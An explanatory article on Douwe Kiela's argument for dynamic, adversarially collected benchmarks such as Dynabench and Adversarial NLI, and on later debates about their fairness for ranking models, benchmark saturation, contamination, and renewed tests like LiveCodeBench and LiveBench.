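# How Douwe Kiela's Case for Dynamic Benchmarks Influenced Later Debates on AI Evaluation

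## Dynabench and the argument against fixed tests

A benchmark is a set of test questions, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks are static, meaning their questions stay the same after release, so laboratories can compare scores from different years. In 2020 and 2021, Douwe Kiela and colleagues at Facebook AI Research (Facebook is now Meta) argued that static benchmarks of language understanding stopped being useful too quickly and overstated the abilities of models that scored well. They proposed dynamic benchmarks, in which people replace or add questions as models improve. They built a website, Dynabench, where people try to write questions that a current model will get wrong.

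According to The Org's *Douwe Kiela*, Kiela worked at Facebook from 2016 to 2021, spent 2022 as head of research at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and then co-founded and ran the startup Contextual AI. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind was hiring more than 20 of the startup's researchers, including Kiela. *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* (Babu and Cai, 2026) reported the same, citing one unnamed source. Google declined to comment.

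### How a fixed test can mislead

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation by checking whether the gap between the first and fifth highest scores on each of 60 language benchmarks was larger than the noise expected from a test of that size. Nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated. Around 2020, researchers usually used the word more loosely, to mean that models had reached the human baseline, the score that people got on the same questions. But models may pass the human baseline and still differ clearly from one another, and, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured.

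A test can also mislead long before it saturates. The standard example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. In Meta AI's (2020) illustration, "Socrates is a man, and men are mortal" entails that Socrates is mortal, contradicts the claim that he is immortal, and is neutral on whether he is a philosopher. For two large static benchmarks, SNLI and the more varied MultiNLI, paid workers read a sentence (the context) and wrote one new sentence (the hypothesis) for each of the three labels, entailment, contradiction and neutral.

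In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the context needed to judge them. It picked the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives about 35%. The classifier could do this because the workers who wrote the hypotheses took shortcuts. To contradict a sentence they used "nobody" or "never", and since many of the SNLI contexts described photographs of dogs, they wrote about cats. Such accidental patterns, which let a model answer correctly without the skill being tested, are called annotation artifacts. They also affect headline scores. Gururangan and colleagues retested three models that did see the context, and the best got 86.5% on SNLI as a whole but 72.7% on the questions that the hypothesis-only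 classifier had missed. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar patterns in hypotheses that language models wrote.

Kiela and colleagues based their case on saturation and artifacts rather than contamination, which is another way a fixed test can fail. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, so the model may reproduce an answer from that data.

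### Paying people to find the mistakes

They chose adversarial data collection, in which people write examples that a given model gets wrong and other people get right. The idea was about a decade old. In 2011 Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, paid workers to find web pages that a hate-speech filter misjudged, with a larger bonus the more confident the filter was in its error. Other people checked each submission. About 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% when staff inspected a sample spread across the filter's confidence scores. The first version of the task had failed, partly because workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so Attenberg and colleagues began showing the filter's result immediately. Kiela's projects kept this feature by using a "model in the loop", which responds live while a person writes examples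 against it.

In 2017, a contest called Build It Break It, The Language Edition brought the approach to linguists. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao et al., 2017) describes the contest, which was adapted from a computer-security competition. "Builders" submitted systems, and "breakers" altered sentences slightly so that a system would get one version right and the other wrong. Changing "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!" might fool a system that treats "mad" as a complaint. Kiela co-wrote a paper that year on Mechanical Turker Descent, a game in which people trained software agents over several rounds. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) credits both projects, along with *Beat the AI* and *Trick Me If You Can*, and claims novelty only for the scale, the number of tasks and the single platform.

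### Adversarial NLI, step by step

Dynabench grew directly out of a dataset that Kiela's group had already collected. *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), by Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), applied the method to natural language inference. Kiela was the last author, and Adina Williams had earlier been first author of the MultiNLI paper.

A paid worker saw a context, usually a short passage from Wikipedia, and a target label. The worker wrote a hypothesis to fit the label, and the model returned its probabilities for all three labels. If the model chose correctly, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it chose wrongly, the worker explained what had probably misled it, and two other people checked whether the worker's label was right, with a third to break ties. Only errors that survived this check could enter the test set. Most of the remaining examples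 became training data for a stronger model, which replaced the old one in the next round.

For instance, a worker wrote, about a passage that mentioned the assassination of the Mexican journalist Roberto Javier Mora García, that another individual "laid waste to" him. This follows from the passage, but the model labeled it neutral. Another worker took a passage on *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film of the same name, and wrote that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The checkers agreed, and they were right in 2019. The answer has been wrong since then because the films have aged, which shows that a question can become outdated for reasons unrelated to models.

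Workers tried to fool BERT, a language model from Google, and then groups of RoBERTa models, a stronger type from Facebook. To track how often workers succeeded, Nie and colleagues used the validated model error rate, which is the share of all collected examples where the model made an error that other people confirmed.

| Round | Model in the loop | Contexts | Validated model error rate | Mean tries | RoBERTa's score after training on all rounds |
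|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 18.33% | 3.4 | 73.8% |
| 2 | RoBERTa group | Wikipedia | 8.07% | 6.4 | 48.9% |
| 3 | Stronger RoBERTa group | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 8.60% | 6.4 | 44.4% |

The slight rise in round 3 reflects the wider range of texts, since the rate fell to 6.92% on Wikipedia passages alone. So the models became harder to fool, and the questions that still fooled them became harder to learn. The same RoBERTa model that scored 44.4% on round 3 scored 92.6% on SNLI and about 91% on MultiNLI. Random guessing gives 33%. Kiela's group later said that models scoring above 90% on the older sets could not exceed 50% on rounds 2 and 3. This is nearly true, though XLNet, a rival model, reached 50.7% on round 2.

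The scores are low partly because the test contains only questions that some model had just failed. This is why BERT scored zero on round 1 before any training on the new data. The results for BERT and XLNet on rounds 2 and 3 are more informative, because neither model was used to choose those questions. Even after training on ANLI, they scored between 43% and 51%, so the workers had found weaknesses that were not unique to RoBERTa.

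When Nie and colleagues tested ANLI for artifacts by hiding the contexts and training RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, it still scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, barely below its scores with the contexts. They took this as a sign of how hard the questions were. They had some support, since a model trained on ANLI alone reached about 86% on MultiNLI, so the training data cannot have been worthless. But 46% is well above chance. As they acknowledged, some clues remained in the wording, though the method had made those clues insufficient for a high score.

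### From one task to four

The Dynabench platform opened in September 2020, and Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues described its design in *Dynabench* (2021). Anyone with a browser could type an example, see the model's answer almost immediately and inspect which words had most influenced it. Other people then confirmed the errors. Once newer models could handle most of the collected examples, a new round would begin with those models.

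Dynabench started with four tasks, which shared an interface but used different procedures. For natural language inference, Kiela and colleagues took over ANLI's three rounds and began a fourth, against two models of different design. Question answering continued *Beat the AI*, by Max Bartolo and others. People asked questions about a Wikipedia passage, and the model counted as fooled if the words it picked out overlapped too little with the person's answer. In sentiment analysis, people tried to make a model misjudge whether a text was positive, negative or neutral. Meta AI gives the example of a glowing restaurant review that begins "The tacos are to die for!" and then says it "stinks" not to be able to return soon. Workers who edited a real review produced more varied sentences than those who started from nothing. For hate speech, the organisers hired and trained analysts, who often wrote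 an entry and then changed it just enough to flip the correct label.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

Kiela and colleagues warn that the rates are not necessarily comparable across tasks, because the interfaces and the models in the loop differed. The figures therefore don't establish that hate speech was the hardest task for models in 2021. The attackers also differed, and a trained analyst with weeks of practice will fool a model more often than a worker paid by the item, whatever the task. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use. The 35% rate for sentiment means that people trying to fool the model succeeded about a third of the time, but the model could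 still read nearly every genuine review correctly.

*Dynabench* does not explain how it arrives at 33.24% for inference. ANLI supplied about 169,000 of the 170,294 examples, and Nie and colleagues had reported a validated model error rate of 9.52% for that dataset. Even if every example from the new fourth round had been a confirmed error, the combined rate would be about 10%.

### The argument, and what it bets on

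Stripped of the platform, the case of Kiela and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. Static benchmarks now saturate quickly.
2. Models with high benchmark scores still fail on simple examples.
3. For systems that people will depend on, the worst case matters more than the average case.
4. So researchers should keep rebuilding their tests against current models.

The evidence for quick saturation was how long models took to match people on each benchmark. Meta AI put this at about 18 years for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about six years for the photographs of ImageNet, and about one year for GLUE, a bundle of language tasks. Nie and colleagues had put the first two at around 15 and seven years. This disagreement within one research group suggests that the passing of a human baseline can be dated only loosely, but the time shortened by either count. These figures show saturation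 in the older sense, though not whether the benchmarks could still distinguish between good models.

The best-supported part of the case was that models with high scores still failed in simple ways. Besides the artifacts in SNLI, Kiela and colleagues could point to question-answering systems that failed when a single sentence was added, and to text classifiers whose output changed when one character changed. Many researchers had responded by writing special static tests for known weaknesses, but *Dynabench* argues that results on such tests can be unstable and that the tests are often too small to support firm conclusions.

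Kiela and colleagues offer much less defence of their preference for the worst case. It is plausible for a hate-speech filter, since people will actively look for gaps in it, but less obviously right for someone choosing a model to sort customer reviews, who mostly wants to know how well it sorts them. They partly concede this when they recommend combining adversarial examples with naturally collected ones to measure both worst-case and ordinary performance. The main dispute afterwards was over whether questions written to fool one model can fairly measure another.

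Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion needs further support. Questions aimed at today's models must remain hard for future models. Kiela and colleagues admitted that they "have no guarantees" of this, but hoped that putting several different models in the loop would come close enough. Another objection is that nobody can track progress on a test that keeps changing. They replied that the field already accepted this problem in machine translation, where an annual competition issues new test sets and researchers accept that scores from different years are not comparable. They also advised testing on every earlier round and on good static benchmarks, which makes the proposal more conservative than their call to "radically rethink benchmarking" suggests.

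An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, according to figures that Kiela and colleagues got from the makers of each dataset. They expected the gap to widen because better models take more attempts to fool. But they thought each example would be worth more, and that adversarial benchmarks "may also last longer". Compared with SNLI, and counting only the value as a test, the benchmark lifetime (the time from release to saturation) would have to double to justify the extra cost.

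There was already some evidence that the data was valuable for training. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data with an equal amount of ANLI, RoBERTa's accuracy on round 1 development questions rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on SNLI barely changed. There was no evidence yet that the benchmark would last longer, and the announcements made much stronger claims than the paper. Meta AI had called the ANLI task "impossible to saturate" in July 2020, and two months later wrote of Dynabench that "the process cannot saturate". A finished round can saturate, because once released it is a static benchmark like any other. Nie and colleagues had been more careful, writing that if ANLI saturated quickly, it would always be possible to collect a new round. That holds as long as somebody pays for the round and people can still find questions that they get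 right and the best models get wrong.

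## Whether questions written to fool a model can measure models

Researchers can use adversarial questions to train models, find their errors, and rank them. Sam Bowman of New York University considers the first two uses promising, but in his talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, which cites Dynabench, he calls adversarial data collection "unfixably broken" as a way of making benchmarks. The sharpest dispute is therefore about ranking, though the evidence on training is also mixed.

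### Training on adversarial questions

Kiela co-wrote papers on two controlled experiments on training, both of which used Dynabench software. For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues recruited 984 workers, 741 of whom wrote questions. Each writer read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions whose answers were phrases in the passage. The researchers randomly assigned writers to fool BERT, to fool another language model, ELECTRA, or to write normally without a model. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage. Those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it, so a writer who always succeeded doubled the pay. Because the assignment was random, differences between the resulting datasets came from the method and not from the kind of writer who chose it.

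Kaushik and colleagues then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on either adversarial questions or an equal number of ordinary ones. Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests. On three test sets from Bartolo's *Beat the AI* project, for example, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 6 to 9 percentage points more often after training on about 11,300 questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary questions. On 12 outside datasets, however, ordinary questions usually produced the better model. BERT did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of the 12, and by more than 10 points on six of those. The main exception was DROP, another adversarially built test.

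The choice of questions probably explains part of this. BERT seems to have been good at finding dates, so writers had no reason to keep asking for them. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that fooled BERT. A model trained only on the questions that fooled BERT gets few examples of a very common kind of question.

Models typically did better when trained on a random sample of all the questions the adversarial writers produced, including failed attempts, than when trained only on the questions that had fooled the target model. This supports ANLI's practice of keeping failed attempts as training data. Kiela and colleagues had recommended mixing ordinary data into tests, and doing the same with training data also helped. When Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 existing questions to the adversarial ones, the disadvantage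 of training on adversarial questions shrank or vanished on more of the outside datasets, but not on all.

That study covered a single round, whereas Kiela and colleagues had designed Dynabench for many. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make this feasible, they limited the natural language inference task to ten passages from old books and two labels, entailed or not entailed. Three groups of workers each wrote 550 hypotheses per round. One group worked without a model, one against a model that never changed, and one against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Eight researchers then wrote 1,000 test hypotheses about the same passages without using a model, so the test's design did not favour the adversarial methods.

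For the first four rounds, ordinary data produced the most accurate model, but by round 20, the model trained on examples written to fool a regularly updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It scored 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. Its training data was more varied and had weaker annotation artifacts. A model that saw only the hypotheses picked the right label for 69.7% of the adversarial examples and 75.4% of the ordinary ones. The adversarial data also helped ALBERT, which had not been used to collect it. ALBERT reached 85.8% with the adversarial data and 83.1% with the ordinary data. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues still judged them better value because accuracy with ordinary data had levelled off early.

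The gains did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two outside tests, the models from all three methods scored about the same as the model they had started from. This was better than the losses in the single-round study, but advocates of the method had hoped for general robustness. The experiment also used about 700 training examples per passage, which would probably be too expensive for a large collection of texts.

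### How far repeated rounds can go

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), Shirali, Abebe and Hardt studied the same question mathematically, using an idealised version of the procedure behind ANLI and Dynabench. They assumed that model builders can always reduce the error rate on the current data to some small level ε, and that annotators find every kind of mistake a model makes. Each new dataset mixes, in equal parts, the original data and the mistakes of each earlier model. The final system takes a majority vote among all the models.

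Suppose ε is 1% and the original data matches the cases of interest. The first model is wrong on at most 1% of cases. Its mistakes make up half of the second dataset, so a second model with 1% error on that dataset can be wrong on at most 2% of those mistakes, or 0.02% of all cases. A majority vote of three models is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong. Three rounds therefore reduce the error from order ε to order ε².

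After that, progress can stall. As rounds accumulate, each model's mistakes take up a smaller share of the data, and a new model can repeat old mistakes while still meeting its 1% target. Shirali and colleagues proved that the error can remain at ε²/8 or more however many rounds there are. This is a worst case, and many sequences of models may do better. Still, when they simulated the process on small images and on SNLI, the error levelled off above zero even though a perfect score was possible. The 20-round experiment does not contradict the theorem, because its models kept improving well past round three but had begun to level off by the end.

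Shirali and colleagues also found a design that can reduce the error further, to the order of ε³. The organisers run the three-round process, collect the mistakes of its majority vote, add them to the data and run the process again. After three such runs, they take a vote among the three majority votes. This design needs nine rounds of annotation instead of three, and each round can start only after the previous one ends.

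Bad labels may be a more immediate problem. No model can learn to predict a random label, so annotators keep finding "mistakes" on cases with random labels. If such cases are more common than ε, they soon make up a substantial share of the dataset. The theorems address whether a dynamic benchmark leads people to build better models, not whether it ranks existing models correctly.

### Finding out what models get wrong

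The least disputed use of these questions is to diagnose which kinds of reasoning a model struggles with. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), an expert linguist spent several hundred hours tagging ANLI's 3,200 development questions with the kinds of reasoning needed to answer them, using a scheme of 40 types. A second expert tagged 200 of the questions, and the two agreed 92% of the time on the broad categories and 75% on the finer ones. Williams and colleagues compare these figures with 50% for chance, which is too low for rare tags, because two people who seldom use a tag will mostly agree by leaving it off. The broad categories are therefore more reliable.

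The tags showed differences that a single score would hide. The strongest model in the study, a RoBERTa model from ANLI's third round, gave the correct label an average probability of 0.52 on questions involving numbers and 0.41 on questions that required working out who or what a phrase referred to.

How often each type occurs is harder to interpret. Questions involving numbers made up 40.8% of round 1, 38.5% of round 2 and 20.3% of round 3. Most of the fall probably comes from the new kinds of text introduced in round 3, since numbers mattered in 39.7% of the questions about Wikipedia passages, 17.2% of those about news and 3.5% of those about fiction. Another possible explanation is that the models learned from earlier rounds, so writers had to look for other weaknesses. Frequencies also depend on what writers think of trying.

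One result also matters for ranking models. A RoBERTa model from round 2 did better on round 3 questions, which were written against a stronger model, than on round 2 questions, which were written against its own group. Depending on the type of reasoning, it gave the correct label an average probability of 0.23 to 0.29 on round 3, compared with 0.16 to 0.21 on round 2. Williams and colleagues suggested using more varied groups of models when collecting questions.

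### Ranking models

Bowman builds a general objection on this pattern. Suppose models A and B are equally good, each missing 10 of 100 questions but none of the same ones. On a test made of the questions A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 100%, while a test made of the questions B missed reverses the scores. The ranking depends entirely on which model the questions were chosen to fool. Models that resemble that one will also score poorly, whatever their ability.

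In the example, the two models' mistakes never overlap, which makes the distortion as large as possible. If B instead missed A's 10 questions and 10 others, A would score 50% and B 0% on a test made of B's errors, which is the right order. The distortion therefore depends on how much different models' mistakes overlap, which only experiments can show.

A test made only of a model's mistakes gives that model an absolute score of zero, however rare the mistakes are. Bowman (2021) points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that annotators often disagree about natural language inference because the answer is a matter of judgement. Even a careful expert will sometimes differ from the majority, and a test made of those cases would give the expert 0%. That score would not mean that the expert cannot understand language. Yet Bowman found papers that drew this kind of conclusion about models from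 ANLI scores, including one that cited ANLI for the claim that language models ignore negation.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman, tested the objection on 18 models. Human-written adversarial questions are expensive, so most of the experiments used an automatic filter. It removes questions from an existing test if simple classifiers, built on one model's internal representation of the text, can usually answer them. The researchers filtered four datasets with each of the 18 models in turn, and the ranking changed depending on which model was used as the filter. Models dropped several places on the tests filtered using them, except for the weakest, which were already at the bottom of the ranking.

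Some of this instability is noise. With the strongest filters, nearly every model's score on MultiNLI fell to between 35% and 45%, and when scores are that close, a few questions can change the ranking. The filters also tended to keep questions on which the original annotators had disagreed, so the comparison relied heavily on the most doubtful labels.

The evidence was thinner for questions written by people. RoBERTa scored markedly below chance on ANLI's second and third rounds, which workers had written against RoBERTa, while most other models scored near chance. But stronger models still tended to do better than weaker ones. The 18 models included only two that writers had worked against, and Phang and colleagues wrote that they could not draw strong conclusions. They thought adversarial test sets could still be viable if researchers compared many models and did not judge a test's difficulty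 by the model used to build it. "Unfixably broken" goes well beyond those findings. The objection is decisive for the model the questions were written against and serious for closely related models, but nobody had shown that human-written sets distort the ranking of unrelated models.

Kiela and colleagues had proposed several safeguards before this argument developed, and the example with A and B shows what each safeguard can do. Here the example also includes a third model, C, which misses 20 of the 100 questions. A and B both answered those 20 correctly.

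| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 ordinary questions | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| A's 10 errors | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| A's and B's 20 errors | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| The 100 ordinary questions, with A's 10 errors counted twice | 82% | 91% | 82% |

Putting both A and B in the loop restores the tie between them, but C, the weakest of the three, now gets a perfect score because nobody collected questions that it gets wrong. The same happens if A is in the loop for one round and B for the next, and models are scored on all rounds. Mixing in ordinary questions shrinks B's false lead over A from 100 points to 9 but doesn't remove it. Reporting the ordinary and adversarial scores separately would be better, because the first would show that A and B are equally good overall and the second that B can handle the questions that defeat A.

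Bowman recommends deciding which features of language a test should cover, hiring careful people to write a representative sample, and checking it thoroughly, even though this is slower and produces a smaller test. Adversarial collection could still help by showing which features are worth studying, and Bowman cites the error analysis of ANLI as an example.

### The screening of Humanity's Last Exam

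The argument matters beyond Dynabench because later benchmarks have also selected questions that models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote them, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. Before a writer could submit a question, several leading models tried it. A short-answer question went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed this screen, from more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped revise the questions and selected the final set in a second round.

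Phan and colleagues cite Dynabench and ANLI as benchmarks that filter questions through several stages, and they list Max Bartolo among the contributors. They therefore knew the earlier work, but the citation does not prove that they took the idea of screening from it. They do not cite Bowman's objection or the study of the 18 models.

Much of the objection applies to the scores Phan and colleagues report, from 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 13.4% for its o3-mini, which was tested on the text-only questions. They acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. But they also present the scores as evidence of a large gap between models and human experts. The screen would have produced low scores at launch for any models that experts could still stump, even if finding each question took thousands of attempts. The pass rate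 is more informative about those models. Fewer than one attempt in five passed the screen, although the experts were trying to write questions the models could not answer.

The exam's rankings are less biased than those of a test built against a single system, because screening questions with several models reduces the penalty on any one of them. The models used for screening are still at a disadvantage against those that were not. Models released later could not have been in the original screen, so comparisons among them are fairer, unless some of them share the screening models' weaknesses.

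Errors in the answer key are harder to avoid. If a writer supplies the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly appears to have failed, and the question passes the screen. If the question stays in the exam, a model can score on it only by giving the same wrong answer. Expert review is supposed to catch such errors, but in July 2025 Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues cite this estimate.

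## Contamination, and the hidden or renewed tests that Kiela's collaborators built

Contamination was not part of the case that Kiela and colleagues made in 2021, but by 2024 it was a central worry. White, Dooley and colleagues explained in *LiveBench* (2024) that most language models now train on large parts of the web, where researchers also publish their benchmarks.

Dynabench offered some protection against contamination as a side effect, because a question written today cannot be in the training data of a model finished last month. But this protection is temporary, because Kiela and colleagues promised to publish all the data they collected, and later models may train on it. A dynamic benchmark therefore resists contamination only while its organisers keep adding new rounds or keep some questions hidden. Kiela's collaborators built software that made both easier, although for other reasons.

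### Submitting the model instead of its score

In 2021, developers usually tested their own models and reported the results, or sent in a file of answers to one dataset. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) described an addition to Dynabench that lets developers upload the model itself instead. The platform then runs it on every dataset for the task, on identical hardware. Tristan Thrush, Adina Williams and Kiela were among the paper's nine authors.

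Their stated aims included reproducible results and fair comparison between old and new models. The platform can run old models on each new round. Kiela and colleagues had called the difficulty of comparing scores on a changing test "probably the main hurdle" to adoption, and rerunning old models is the best answer anyone on the project gave to it.

The same arrangement can keep a test secret, since the questions never have to leave the platform. Ma and colleagues made little use of this. They ranked models partly on SNLI, the three rounds of ANLI and the development questions of SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, all of which were already public. The arrangement also requires developers to hand over their models. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep it on their own servers, so anyone who tests it has to send them the questions.

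### The Dynascore

Dynaboard combines several measures into one score, the Dynascore. The idea comes from *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020), which uses economics to compare what leaderboards reward with what users want. A leaderboard rewards a gain in accuracy only if it changes a model's rank, and most leaderboards ignore running costs, fairness and robustness. If the best model on a task scores 92% and a simple one scores 81%, a small, cheap model that scores 85% might suit many people, but the leaderboard gives nobody a reason to build it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggested letting each user weight the measures and re-rank the models. They also mentioned ANLI as a moving target that is harder to overfit. Kiela and colleagues cited their paper when planning Dynabench's leaderboards, and Ethayarajh later became a joint first author of *Dynaboard*.

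The platform measures performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. For fairness, it swaps names or gendered words in the test questions and checks whether the model's answers change. For robustness, it does the same with typing errors and paraphrases. The five measures have different units, so the Dynascore converts them into points of performance:

1. It expresses each measure so that more is better. Memory used, for instance, becomes memory saved out of 16 GB.
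2. It sorts the models by performance. For each pair of neighbours, it divides the difference in the measure by the difference in performance, ignoring the signs. The average of these ratios is the exchange rate.
3. It divides each measure by its exchange rate and takes a weighted average. By default, performance gets half the weight, and the other measures share the rest equally.

Suppose three models, A, B and C, are compared only on accuracy and memory. A and B differ by 6 GB of memory and 5 points of accuracy, or 1.2 GB per point. For B and C, the figure is 0.4 GB per point. The exchange rate is the average of the two, 0.8 GB per point.

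| Model | Accuracy | Memory saved | Memory saved, in accuracy points | Dynascore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 4 GB | 5 | 47.5 |
| B | 85% | 10 GB | 12.5 | 48.75 |
| C | 80% | 12 GB | 15 | 47.5 |

B wins under the default weights, but A wins by 73 points to 70.5 if a user puts four-fifths of the weight on accuracy.

The exchange rate depends on which models are on the leaderboard, so adding even a model that nobody should choose can reorder the others. If someone adds model D, which has 79% accuracy and saves 2 GB, it is worse than the others on both measures. But C and D differ by 10 GB and only one point of accuracy, which raises the exchange rate to about 3.9 GB per point. Memory then counts for less, and A overtakes B by 45.5 to 43.8.

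Something similar happened in the published results for natural language inference. ALBERT and T5 differed by only 0.13 points in performance but by 8.44 GB in memory, or about 65 GB per point. No other pair of neighbouring models exceeded 3 GB per point. This one pair raised the average to about 12, so saving 8 GB added less than a tenth of a point to a model's Dynascore. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the treatment of very small gaps can change the rankings, and they describe the exchange rates as a starting point for users to adjust.

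With the default weights, ranking models by Dynascore instead of performance swapped only two pairs across the four tasks. In sentiment analysis, a baseline that always gives the most common answer overtook FastText, an older classifier, despite performing 17 points worse. The baseline had perfect fairness and robustness scores because its answer stays the same even when a name in the text changes. But when Ma and colleagues gave more weight to speed and memory, FastText rose from last place to third.

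### From Dynatask to MLCommons

Adding a task to Dynabench originally took months of programming. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to writing a short file that lists the task's inputs, outputs and measures. The software then generated the leaderboard and the pages where people write and check examples. Anyone could propose a task, but an administrator had to approve it, and the proposers had to find and pay their own workers.

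A person who writes an example in Dynatask also supplies its correct answer. Dynatask removes that answer before passing the example to the model in the loop, then compares the model's response with it. This keeps the answer out of the model's input, but the answer could still be in the training data. Thrush and colleagues do not present this step as a defence against contamination.

By then the platform had 24 tasks, 589 uploaded models and about 559,000 examples. It had run 38 rounds, fewer than two per task on average. Many tasks were new, but this was far from the continual renewal that Kiela and colleagues had proposed. Some users wanted only the hosting. The organisers of a machine translation competition covering more than 10,000 language pairs, for example, used Dynabench to run and score the entries but did not collect any data on it.

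MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its hardware benchmarks, then took on Dynabench and formed a working group to develop it. MLCommons planned to use the platform for DataPerf, a competition in which people improve datasets instead of models. Kiela gave a talk called *Dynabench <3 DataPerf* at a 2022 workshop. The leaderboards for the 2023 DataPerf challenges ran on Dynabench, according to Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking*. In one challenge, participants had to devise a strategy for choosing which training data to buy with limited information.

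In July 2025, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* still listed plans for Dynabench, including three new tasks a year and better support for experiments with large language models. It also listed finding a "sustainable funding model", which suggests that money was a problem. Writing new questions for every generation of models needs steady funding. The plans do not show how many people were using the platform.

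### What the collaborators did next

Of Kiela's collaborators, Max Bartolo stayed most involved with Dynabench, and in 2025 was co-leading its group at MLCommons while running a modelling team at the AI company Cohere. Earlier, Bartolo had tried to make adversarial data cheaper to collect by having a model generate the questions. An ELECTRA model that Bartolo trained this way scored 82.7 on Dynabench's question-answering leaderboard, compared with 76.1 for the platform's standard ELECTRA. Bartolo also worked on Adversarial Nibbler, a DataPerf challenge that applies adversarial data collection to image generators by having people write harmless-looking prompts that lead to unsafe pictures.

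Thrush led Winoground, a 2022 benchmark, with co-authors including Bartolo, Williams and Kiela. Each of its 400 items has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and a model has to match each caption to its picture. Experts wrote the benchmark by hand and it is static, so the group that had argued for dynamic benchmarks kept making static ones too.

Williams became one of the organisers of BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023 and limits training text to 100 million words or fewer. Its purpose is to study how models can learn from roughly as much language as a child hears, but a small, known body of text is also much easier to check for test questions. Ethayarajh, Yejin Choi and Swabha Swayamdipta developed a measure of how difficult a dataset is for a given type of model. It compares how confidently the model predicts the right label with and without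 seeing the input. If the hypothesis alone makes the label much easier to predict, the dataset probably contains annotation artifacts.

### Renewing a test by date

The best-known renewed benchmarks of 2024 took their questions from events in the world instead of from models' mistakes. For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded each problem's date. They tested each model on problems published after its training data ended.

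The dates also revealed likely contamination. One DeepSeek model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from the contest site LeetCode but almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable fall, which suggests that the later problems weren't simply harder. DeepSeek's scores also didn't fall much on problems from AtCoder, another contest site. The most likely explanation is that the training data included LeetCode problems.

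*LiveBench* covers more subjects, including mathematics, reasoning and data analysis, and draws on recent contests, papers, news articles and datasets. White and colleagues replace about a sixth of its 1,000 questions each month and keep the new ones private for a month. The benchmark remains in use, and *Position* (2026) analysed the results of 58 models on it.

| | Dynabench | LiveCodeBench | LiveBench |
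|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new questions | People trying to fool a current model | Programming contests | Recent contests, papers, news and datasets, plus generated puzzles |
| Reason to renew | Newer models can answer most of the old questions | New contests take place | A monthly schedule, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks |
| Main problem addressed | Saturation and artifacts | Contamination | Contamination, and also saturation |

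Neither *LiveCodeBench* nor *LiveBench* cites Kiela's work, so there is no documented influence. *LiveBench* does reuse problems from *LiveCodeBench*. *DeepFact* (2026), a later paper on checking the accuracy of AI-written research reports, cites Dynabench and ANLI but distinguishes them from benchmarks that change because the world changes.

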